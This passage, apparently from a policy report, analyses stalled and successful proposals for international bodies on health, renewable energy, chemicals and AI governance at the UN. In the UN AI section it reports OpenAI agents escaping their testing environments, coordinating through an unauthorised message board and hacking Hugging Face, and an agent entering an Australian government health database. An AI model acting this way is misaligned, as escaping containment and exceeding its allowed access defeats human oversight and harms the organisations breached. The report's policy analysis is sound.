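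This proposal stalled even though no existing organisation felt threatened by it. The experts wanted the WHO to coordinate the work, advised building on existing institutions wherever possible, and described the convention as a supplement to patents rather than a replacement for them. The obstacle was the governments that would have had to pay or give up control. Regmi, Kaas-Hansen and Iversen (2013) observed in *Beyond access to medicines* that members afterwards agreed the problem was urgent but could not settle on a model or on funding. The German government published its first global health strategy soon after the debate, and Fehr and Razum (2014) found in *The German government's global health strategy* that it did not mention the proposed agreement.

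The sponsors might have done better by asking for less. A convention that counted each country's own spending and had no common fund would have removed the main American objection, though not the German one. But it would also have given up the money that made international coordination possible. The experts thought that coordination works best when the coordinator controls a significant part of the funding.

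### A council of leaders and $10 billion a year

COVID-19 made health funding a concern of presidents and finance ministers. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO had set up at its members' request, called for a Global Health Threats Council, a stronger WHO and a new treaty. The panel's chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. The council would have about 20 members, including heads of state and government from every region, and be small enough to act quickly. The Independent Panel (2021) expected it to keep leaders committed between pandemics and hold governments to account.

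The council would also allocate and monitor money. UN News' *Current system will not protect us from the next pandemic* (2021) gives the panel's figures as at least $10 billion a year for preparedness and up to $100 billion to draw on when a pandemic threatens.

In June 2021 the G20 High Level Independent Panel made a similar proposal, focused on financing. Its report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age*, recommended a Global Health Threats Fund of $10 billion a year, overseen by a board of health and finance ministers drawn mainly from the G20. It also called for another $5 billion a year for institutions such as the WHO, according to Future Care Capital. The total of $75 billion over five years would have at least doubled international spending on preparedness.

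The main argument for a council was that health ministers have too little power. They run the World Health Assembly, but they cannot close borders, pay workers to stay at home or lend billions to vaccine factories. An opinion article in the Independent argued that presidents, prime ministers and finance ministers should take responsibility for pandemics before an outbreak as well as after it. The panel's members also pointed out in Think Global Health that governments had ignored a proposal for a similar council after the West African Ebola epidemic. Between the 2009 flu pandemic and COVID-19, various panels produced 16 reviews of preparedness, and governments took a "pick and mix approach" to their advice (The Independent Panel's *A road map for a world protected from pandemic threats* (2023)).

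### Why the council did not appear

The panel wanted the UN General Assembly to create the council by resolution. That is an easy legal route, but it would have put the council outside the WHO and in practice above it. The WHO's members would have had to answer to leaders who were not part of the World Health Assembly and who controlled far more money. Another objection, to the G20 panel's proposed board, was that most developing countries would have had no seat of their own on it, whereas each has a vote in the World Health Assembly.

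In 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, proposed his own council of leaders, tied to the WHO's constitution and governing bodies, and warned that parallel structures would divide global health further. That year the WHO's executive board also set up a standing committee on health emergencies. Its members are government representatives on the board, so it let WHO members discuss emergencies without involving heads of state.

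The rivalry probably mattered, but so did a lack of demand. By 2022 most leaders were trying to put the pandemic behind them, and the treaty negotiations gave them a way to show progress without joining another council. The declaration on pandemics they approved at the UN in September 2023 did not create a council, and governments still have not created one. Like any body created by resolution, the council would have had no legal power over governments, so its influence would have depended on the fund.

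### The Pandemic Fund

Governments did create the Pandemic Fund. The World Bank's board approved it in June 2022, and it opened that November. It gives grants to poorer countries for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers. Its founders avoided the quarrel over the council by giving the fund a narrow job and the WHO a part in it. The WHO chairs the expert panel that assesses applications, and recipient countries have as many votes on the governing board as donor governments.

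The fund relies entirely on voluntary contributions and started with about $2 billion in pledges. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds, including $129 million in fast-tracked grants for countries facing mpox, and then planned a third round of $500 million. If the first two rounds cover two years, the fund was awarding about $440 million a year, just over 4% of the $10 billion that each panel had wanted.

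The fund has still done better than the research fund, which raised about $11 million. Finance ministers had just seen what a pandemic could cost, and no government had to contribute a fixed share. The World Bank already had the staff and legal arrangements for holding donors' money, so the fund needed neither a new organisation nor a ratified treaty. In November 2025 the G20's panel, reconvened by South Africa, published a second report. The P4H Network's *Closing the deal* summarises the panel's findings as some progress since 2021, including the fund and a G20 task force of finance and health officials, but not enough investment to match the growing risks.

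### The Pandemic Agreement

The Independent Panel's call for a treaty was better received than its call for a council. WHO members opened negotiations after a special session of the Assembly in late 2021, and on 20 May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, the second convention under Article 19. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement creates no new organisation. Its parties will hold their own meetings, and the WHO will act as their secretariat.

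The pandemic agreement is still not law. Members adopted it but left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens, and the benefits that come from them, to an annex. According to UN News' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026), the agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is complete. No country has therefore ratified it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Members had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026 but are now aiming for the Assembly of May 2027.

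The dispute goes back at least to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. Members responded in 2011 with special rules for influenza. Manufacturers that receive the virus through the WHO's laboratories sign contracts to provide vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend this bargain to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their output of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO as they produced it. They would donate at least half of this and sell the rest to the WHO at affordable prices.

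The difficulty is that companies now need physical virus samples less than they did in 2007. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines from it within days. If a sequence is in an open database, a company can download it without promising anything in return.

The Africa Group, the bloc of African countries in the talks, has proposed a "federated model" to deal with this. Countries or regions would keep the samples and data, and a manufacturer could use them only after accepting a data agreement with the country or region and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Algeria, speaking for the group in November, said nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Almost all the regional blocs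 that spoke at the opening of the previous round in September had also insisted on contracts (Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

Some negotiators reply that manufacturers may be able to get sequences elsewhere. Pakistan answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access under agreed rules. Rich countries are also wary of obligations on their companies. In September the EU said that technology transfer must be "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms" (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration on Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed for General Assembly Approval*). Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries from several regions, said that no country wants to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

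Developing countries have the better argument about timing. Once a company has the sequence and a pandemic has begun, its home government and richest customers will compete for every dose, and the WHO will have little to bargain with. The objections to the federated model are practical. Requiring a contract before every use could slow university researchers and small companies in the first weeks of an outbreak, and the model works only if enough countries keep their sequences out of open databases. Exempting academic users and requiring contracts only from manufacturers would address much of this, though companies might then obtain data through universities.

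Negotiators still spend a lot of time on details. In September they discussed which pathogens the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) should cover, which laboratories and databases should take part, and who an advisory group should report to. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that they reached no consensus but were moving closer together. The ninth round ended on 13 November without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March. Members will elect the WHO's next director-general in May 2027, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, thinks the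 campaign will inevitably affect the talks.

### The US withdrawal

The United States will not be a party to any of this. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the WHO on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the country left on 22 January 2026. The WHO is one of many international bodies it has left. The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to withdraw on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year. It left with about $260 million in dues unpaid.

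The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, giving nearly $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023, most of it voluntary. In May 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion the WHO had first proposed. The WHO planned to cut more than a fifth of its staff, and the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%. The WHO shrank but did not close when one country left, because it had a much broader base of funders than the computing bureau IBI.

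American policy also affects the pathogen talks from outside. On 12 October 2026 the General Assembly voted 153 to 3 for a non-binding declaration calling for the annex to be finished, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. The United States has signed separate memoranda with several African governments, and Patnaik (2026), in *A Closer Look*, compiles their provisions on sharing specimens and biological data. If the United States can get samples directly from the countries where outbreaks are likely, American companies will have less reason to sign contracts with the WHO. Those African governments would also weaken their own bloc's bargaining position, though a poor country that urgently needs health funding may reasonably prefer a definite agreement now to a share of vaccines later.

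### New bodies or a stronger WHO

Critics of new health bodies say the field has too many already. The Global Fund pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, Gavi buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI funds the development of new ones. Each has its own board, donors and reporting rules, and a health ministry with a few dozen officials has to deal with all of them. A council with its own fund would have competed with them for money from the same donor governments, and a board of leaders might have given instructions that conflicted with the World Health Assembly's.

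The usual reply is that the WHO cannot lead in its present condition. Before the recent increases, dues covered less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest was earmarked, so the WHO could have plenty of money for polio and too little for emergencies or advice to governments. A government that wants fast action in a pandemic therefore has some reason to look elsewhere. Glassman and Smitham (2025) note in *A Package of Reforms for Financing Pandemic Preparedness and Response* that the Independent Panel accepted part of this reasoning and asked for higher dues as well as a council. In 2022 members agreed to raise dues in stages until they cover half of the WHO's core budget, by about 2030.

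The reply is right that the WHO is weak, but that is mostly an argument for funding it properly. A new council would not have freed any of the earmarked money. The case for a council depends on whether leaders would keep attending once the memory of a pandemic had faded, and the 16 reviews before COVID-19 give little reason to think they would. The case for separate funds is stronger. Donors gave the Global Fund and Gavi far more than they would probably have given the WHO in unconditional funding, because they could see what the money bought and had seats on the boards.

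Budget cuts have now prompted discussion of mergers. A joint task force on global health reform, convened by the WHO, was finishing an interim report in the first week of December 2026, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 909* (2026). The newsletter's editor, Kristof Decoster, had found "nothing sensational" in it so far.

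## Two proposals that succeeded: the renewable energy agency and the chemicals panel

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) started with several of the same handicaps as the failed proposals. The United States, China and Russia did not sign its founding treaty at first, and an older organisation thought it was already doing the work. Yet IRENA opened a little over two years after its founding conference and had 171 members by January 2026. The second success, a UN science panel on chemicals, is a much more modest body, and governments still needed three years to agree on it.

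### From Nairobi to the German government

At a 1981 UN conference in Nairobi on new sources of energy, many developing countries asked for an international organisation for renewable energy. They wanted it mainly to monitor whether rich countries kept their promises of money and technology. The rich countries refused. The Reagan administration also opposed a plan for an energy body inside the World Bank. Oil prices then fell, and governments lost interest.

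Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament, revived the idea in 1990, proposing a solar energy agency within the UN that would do for renewables what the IAEA had done for nuclear power. Germany had a conservative-led government, so Scheer turned to Austria, whose chancellor was a Social Democrat, and Austria raised the idea at the General Assembly. *IRENA and Germany's Foreign Renewable Energy Policy* (Roehrkasten and Westphal, 2013), which draws on interviews with almost twenty people involved in founding the agency, reports that the proposal never reached the agenda of the 1992 Earth Summit. Scheer blamed UN bodies and energy organisations that wanted no competitor, governments already dissatisfied with existing UN bodies, and a general resistance to renewables.

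The strongest competitor was the International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialised countries had set up after the oil shock of the early 1970s. William Ramsay, its former deputy head, told the political scientist Van de Graaf that the IEA had "pushed back IRENA two or three times" (*Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*). The IEA had a reasonable case. It had worked on renewables for decades, and Claude Mandil, a former director, argued that an agency devoted to one kind of energy becomes a lobby for it.

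Scheer's supporters thought the IEA was already a lobby for fossil fuels and nuclear power. In 1998 it forecast about 48 gigawatts of wind power worldwide by 2020, a level reached in 2004. In 2002 it raised the forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed by summer 2008. The supporters also had commercial interests. Van de Graaf points out that seven of the ten largest wind turbine makers in 2007 came from Germany, Denmark and Spain, which became IRENA's main sponsors.

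The German government itself held the idea back for several years. The Social Democrats and Greens put the agency into their coalition agreement in 2002, but the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, was reluctant to promote a plan so closely associated with a Social Democrat. His ministry was also campaigning for a UN environment organisation and did not want to ask for two new bodies at once. It commissioned a study from a team that included Frank Biermann and Sebastian Oberthür, who had taken opposite sides in the debate over a world environment organisation. The 2005 study concluded that an intergovernmental organisation would be best but that governments would probably not accept one, and it recommended a looser partnership. Less than four years later, Germany founded the agency as an intergovernmental organisation.

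The 2005 election helped because it gave the Social Democrats the environment, development and foreign ministries. The economics ministry, led by a conservative, did not want to weaken the IEA, but it did not obstruct the plan.

### Leaving the UN route

In 2006 and 2007 Germany was still working through the UN. Speaking for the EU, it asked the Commission on Sustainable Development to set renewable energy targets with deadlines. Gulf states led by Saudi Arabia resisted. The chairman offered a compromise without targets, which the EU and Switzerland rejected, and the talks ended without an agreement. The German environment ministry decided to stop seeking a consensus that oil exporters could block and to start with the governments that wanted an agency.

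Three former ambassadors toured Asia, Africa and the Americas to seek support for the renewable energy agency. African governments were the most supportive, and several countries hoped that membership would bring money. In Asia, only South Korea showed clear interest. Denmark and Spain began to lobby alongside Germany after a first preparatory conference in Berlin in April 2008, and negotiators agreed on the treaty text in Madrid that October. The German environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, wanted the agency founded before the campaign for the 2009 federal election.

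Germany won support partly by proposing an agency with very little authority. Scheer had wanted the agency to help set standards, but the German proposal promised that it would draw up no regulations or treaties and would advise only governments that asked. The proposal also avoided criticizing oil or nuclear power. But the sponsors ensured that no single member could block IRENA's decisions. In its Assembly, where each member has one vote, a decision is treated as agreed if no more than two members object.

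On 26 January 2009, 75 states signed the renewable energy agency's founding treaty in Bonn, more than the roughly 50 the organisers had hoped for. The states that did not sign included the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Japan, Canada, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. China and Brazil feared constraints on their energy policies. The United States, Britain, Japan and Canada did not want a second energy organisation alongside the IEA.

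The treaty needed 25 ratifications, from any states. Israel supplied the last on 8 June 2010, and the treaty entered into force a month later, less than 18 months after the conference. Germany was the only G8 country among the first 25, which also included Liechtenstein, Palau and Tonga, according to the list kept by the treaty's depositary (German Federal Foreign Office, *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency*, 2026). The computing centre of 1951 needed only ten ratifications, also from any states, but took ten years to get them. Its purpose had faded while governments waited, whereas high oil prices and concern about the climate were making renewable energy more attractive.

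### The contest for the seat

Germany wanted IRENA's headquarters in Bonn but left the question open at the founding conference, to give other interested governments a reason to join. This led to rival bids from Vienna, Copenhagen and Abu Dhabi, though Copenhagen later withdrew. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered $136 million over six years, against about $11 million from Germany, and promised a further $50 million a year for seven years to finance projects in developing countries. The $136 million alone averaged almost $23 million a year, more than IRENA's core budget of about $16 million in 2012.

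By the time the signatories met in Egypt in June 2009 to choose the agency's host, almost 60 more countries had signed. They chose Abu Dhabi, an oil exporter, over Bonn, although other oil exporters had driven Germany out of the UN talks. Half of the EU's members did not support Bonn, and neither the German chancellor nor the foreign minister had campaigned for it. Germany got a technology centre in Bonn as consolation.

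The United States signed at the same meeting. Ramsay thought joining was "a fairly inexpensive way" for President Obama to distinguish himself from President Bush. Britain, Japan and Australia followed its lead, and the four then worked from inside to restrict IRENA's budget and confine it to developing countries. China joined in 2014, Russia in 2015 and Canada in 2019. Brazil applied in 2018 but has still not completed its accession. Van de Graaf argues that sceptical governments joined because they would rather influence an agency that was going ahead anyway than watch from outside.

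IRENA nearly ran out of money before it formally opened. The signatories had approved $14 million for 2010, but only about $5 million had arrived by June, and the agency froze its spending. Several countries, the largest being the United States and Japan, withheld promised money, citing poor financial management by the interim director, Hélène Pelosse. She resigned that October and accused the UAE of forcing her out. Extra money from the UAE kept the agency going, and Adnan Amin, an experienced Kenyan UN official, took over.

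IRENA's dues now follow the UN scale. IRENA's *Decision on the Work Programme and Budget for 2024-2025* set a two-year budget of $64.8 million, including $44.8 million in dues. Germany and the UAE gave the rest on top of their dues. The table divides that budget assuming the American share of dues was 22%, as on the UN scale.

| Source | Amount, 2024–2025 | Share of budget | Share if the US pays nothing and nobody replaces it |
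|---|---|---|---|
| Dues from the United States | $9.9 million | 15% | none |
| Dues from all other members | $34.9 million | 54% | 64% |
| Extra money from Germany | $10.9 million | 17% | 20% |
| Extra money from the UAE | $9.1 million | 14% | 17% |

### A science panel on chemicals

Governments have had a scientific panel on climate change since 1988 and one on biodiversity since 2012, but they had none on pollution until 2025. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly agreed in principle to create one and set up a working group to design it by the end of 2024. The group missed the deadline. It resumed its third session in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025, and on 20 June governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. According to Bloor (2025), *The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel for Chemicals, Waste and Pollution is Born*, 107 states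 agreed to it.

An advisory panel was easier to agree on than a chemicals agency would have been, because it committed governments to little and needed no ratification. Governments could also copy the two older panels, as the UN has since done for AI. No existing organisation stood to lose its main task, since work on chemicals was already spread across several bodies, including the World Health Organization. The disadvantage, as IISD's *Panel Fulfils Science-Policy Trifecta to Tackle Triple Planetary Crisis* notes, is that the panel has no single obvious user for its advice. Unlike the climate panel, which advises one large treaty, it will have to work out its role among many.

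The negotiators still could not agree on the panel's purpose. Down To Earth's *UN countries form global science panel on chemical pollution* reports that they argued over references to gender, and that the agreed text did not make protecting human health and the environment the panel's core objective. Parts of the text on scope, functions and operating principles also remained in dispute, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025). So the founders secured the panel by postponing much of its design to its first plenary meeting.

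One dispute was over conflicts of interest, which are harder to handle for chemicals than for most sciences because much of the knowledge about how a substance behaves belongs to the company that makes it. If the panel excludes industry scientists, it may lose data that nobody else has, but if it appoints them freely, manufacturers will help to judge their own products. A reasonable compromise would be to require experts to declare their interests and to keep company employees out of the final drafting, though someone would have to check the declarations.

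Governments also disagreed about voting. If the panel can decide only by consensus, a few countries with large chemical industries could delay a study or weaken its summary, but if it can vote, they may ignore reports they opposed. IDDRI, a French research institute, warned that the consensus rule can allow "all kinds of deadlock". Under IRENA's rule, two objections are not enough to block a decision. That would be a sensible compromise, but governments wrote the rule for an agency that many of the sceptics had not yet joined, whereas sceptics took part in the chemicals negotiations from the start.

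The third difficulty was money, because the panel relies on voluntary contributions. Governments can withhold these, as two did from UNEP in 1997. Developing countries also want help to send experts and collect data, because otherwise most of the evidence will come from rich countries.

### The American order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes them as working against American security, prosperity or sovereignty. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes IRENA, the climate treaty, and the climate and biodiversity panels on which governments had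 modelled the chemicals panel. It does not include UNEP or the chemicals panel itself.

The US withdrawal was announced days before IRENA's annual Assembly in Abu Dhabi. Director-general Francesco La Camera told reporters at the Assembly that the loss would affect 22% of the budget, according to Antara's *US withdrawal won't affect energy transition support in ASEAN*. He called it manageable and began looking for other funds. The Assembly still adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027. Later that month, the Council's vice-chair, from Togo, spoke of "testing times" for the agency.

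The United States had not yet legally left IRENA. La Camera said in January that the agency had received no formal notice, and that a member which gives notice leaves at the end of that year and owes its dues until then (Little Bunker, 2026). The German government's list of 8 July still showed the United States as a member, and neither it nor the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency* recorded a withdrawal. If Washington gives no notice before 31 December 2026, it will remain a member through 2027 and owe another year of dues. That may not help IRENA much, because the January order also requires American agencies to stop funding it, and the United States left the WHO with its dues unpaid.

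### When a large member leaves

IRENA's origins give it some protection against an American withdrawal. Its sponsors designed it to open without the United States, and the two governments that most wanted to host it still pay almost a third of its budget on top of their dues. If the other members replaced the American share in proportion to their present dues, each would pay about 28% more. The increase would be unwelcome but small, roughly $5 million a year in total. Withdrawal would also remove a government that spent IRENA's early years trying to keep its budget down.

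A body can still fail even if its founders joined willingly, though. The computing bureau IBI also began with the states that chose to join, and it closed after its three main funders left. IRENA differs mainly in having a much broader base of paying members. IBI's funders could also turn to UNESCO's rival programme, whereas most of IRENA's members cannot become full members of the IEA because full membership is open only to developed countries.

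IRENA made itself more dependent on the United States than it needed to be by adopting the UN scale, which assigned more than a fifth of the dues to a country that had not wanted the agency. Capping any member's share at 10% would have reduced this dependence, though Germany and other middle-sized payers would have owed more from the start. Replacing the American money through higher dues would create a similar problem, because China would then pay about a quarter of the total.

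The older IEA, whose leading members had opposed IRENA, could also lose members. In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States might consider leaving it unless it changed its approach to climate issues (Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026)). The IEA began as a small group of countries with similar interests, so a restricted membership does not guarantee that members will stay any more than a wide one does.

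Starting with willing states probably makes a body sturdier if it provides advice and data, as IRENA does. Kenya can use a study of solar costs whether or not the United States helped pay for it. The same method would work less well for inspection, since inspectors cannot visit sites in a country that has left. The biological weapons negotiators faced that problem in 2001, and none tried to go on without the United States.

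## The United Nations: a scientific panel and a dialogue instead of an AI agency

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed an advisory body on AI and asked it, among other things, to consider the functions, form and timing of a new international agency. It had 38 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI. In September 2024 the body advised against creating an agency for the time being. No government had proposed one at the UN, so the idea does not count as a stalled proposal.

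### Why the advisory body said "not now"

The members' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, gives two reasons for not recommending an agency. The case for one that could monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year, which in practice ruled out a treaty. Guterres's instructions to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" further discouraged them from proposing an agency.

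The second reason was a political forecast that has held up well, but the first deserves more scrutiny. The members thought the comparison with the IAEA was weak because nuclear energy depends on particular materials that governments mostly control. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members did not expect either to be true of AI weapons. They found the aviation and shipping agencies an imperfect model too, since those agencies deal with settled technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones.

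These points apply better to AI in general than to the most capable models. The same report notes that two countries have half of the world's largest data centres, and that none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models is in a developing country. An agency that watched only the sites where companies train the biggest models would have far fewer to visit than the broad comparison suggests. It would still face the problem that people can copy a finished model, because it is software.

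The members recommended seven smaller measures instead: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and shared computing, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They also pointed to bodies that work without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members review one another's compliance, and countries that ignore its recommendations damage their reputations.

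The members did say that they might change their minds given the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the release of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their promises and coordinate emergency responses. The members warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear.

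Events in 2026 have arguably met the first of these thresholds. In July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The escape was a failure of containment in the ordinary sense, although investigators could trace the agents to their maker. But the thresholds have no legal effect. The advisory body gave nobody the job of declaring that AI had crossed one, and it left governments to decide whether to start formal talks.

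### What governments created

Governments accepted the first two recommendations almost at once. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, part of a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future, and in it agreed to set up a panel and start a dialogue. Settling the details took another eleven months. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, passed without a vote on 26 August 2025. It covers only non-military AI.

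The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger but are not supposed to tell governments what to do about it. They work from existing research. The advisory body had suggested that the panel commission new research on whether the world needed an agency, but the resolution does not include this task.

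The panel has no right to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand documents from a company. It depends on what researchers and companies publish or choose to share, which is a serious limitation because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they release.

The dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It is held alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its subjects include safety, human rights, open-source software and help for poorer countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting, and nobody negotiates a binding text. Five-minute speeches from each of the UN's 193 members would take about 16 hours, filling both working days.

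The advisory body had also hoped governments would use the dialogue to share information about AI incidents, as IAEA members do about nuclear safety, but the resolution's list of subjects leaves this out. A year later Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

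### Choosing the members

Guterres issued an open call, and more than 2,600 people applied or accepted nomination, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgement. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. Guterres then sent the Assembly a single list of 40 names.

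Such lists often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The British delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules.

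The panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit. The resolution called for the panel to present its annual report there. In September the panel published a brief on AI agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend, which described the July breakout in detail.

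The brief appeared about two months after the events, which is fast for a UN body. One reason is probably that governments do not have to approve the panel's text, whereas governments in the climate panel approve the summary of each report line by line. But a government can easily disown a finding it never approved.

### Who pays

Resolution 79/325 gives the panel and the dialogue no budget. The Secretariat has to support both "within existing resources and mandates", which means borrowing staff and money from other work. The Assembly also encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, on condition that the UN discloses the contributions. Spain, for example, offered to host the panel's first meeting in person. AI companies may help fund a panel that assesses the risks of their products. Disclosure helps outsiders notice such conflicts of interest, but a limit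 on the share of funding from any one company would be a stronger protection.

The UN's resources are shrinking. It is short of cash because members pay late or not at all, and the UN80 review is looking for savings. The penalty for not paying is slow to take effect. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. With its 22% share, the United States could owe almost 44% of a year's regular budget before the rule applied. On the day it appointed the panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough to fall below that limit.

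Because of the shortage, the Secretariat is losing staff and has fewer people to lend to the panel and the dialogue. Poorer countries also need help with travel, which the resolution leaves to donors. Paying $6,000 each for two officials from 50 countries to attend the dialogue would cost only $600,000. But without reliable funding for even that, most participants in a meeting meant to give every country a voice will come from countries that can afford the flights and already have AI experts in government.

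### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to call a meeting of ministers on advanced AI. The Council had debated AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Center reports that France argued for involving the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise that people could use for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and such threats are the Council's business.

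The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common standards and some form of verification. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and wanted governments to write rules within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted more transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents.

Russia was much less enthusiastic. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Shang and Tan (2026) write that the Russian delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and proceed by consensus. Any of the five permanent members can veto a Council decision, so given these positions the Council could not have created an oversight body.

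### The American position

The American objection starts from sovereignty. In February the US delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the American view, the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide this century's economic and strategic competition. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He promised to encourage the technology while watching it closely.

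The next day Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology. The United States was also working on a narrow deal with China about AI incidents around that time. In August 2025 it had let resolution 79/325 pass without asking for a vote. The United States therefore objects mainly to institutions that could give other governments some authority over American companies, and it treats even a panel that only writes reports as a possible first step toward one.

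This fear has some basis in history, because the IAEA acquired duties that its founders had not agreed on. But each state had to accept those duties separately. The AI panel could not become a regulator without further decisions by governments, and a General Assembly resolution could not force the United States to obey such a regulator.

The American list of proper UN tasks also includes peace and security, which makes the American case harder to defend. If AI agents can break into government systems or help somebody make a biological weapon, the subject falls within the UN's oldest task. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no say in how the United States regulates OpenAI, and it is hard to see why it should leave the matter entirely to American policy after such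 a breach. Washington could reply that the two governments can deal with such cases directly. That is probably true for a close ally like Australia, but less so for a country with little influence in Washington.

### China's answer

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, took nearly the opposite position. He wanted countries to develop AI together, with equal attention to development and security, and said that each should be free to choose its own technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that would force countries to take sides, and against unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony" (ABC News). He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese companies release many of these, so the advice suits China's commercial and diplomatic interests.

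China supports the UN's work and voted with most developing countries for the panel's members. In February the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries that speaks jointly with China at the UN, said it wanted "comprehensive international frameworks" with a fair place for its members. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China asked the panel to make help for poorer countries a "core issue", whereas France and Britain's priority in the Council was control of the most dangerous systems. China's support for discussing AI at the UN does not commit it to letting outsiders inspect its laboratories.

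### Guterres's call for independent oversight

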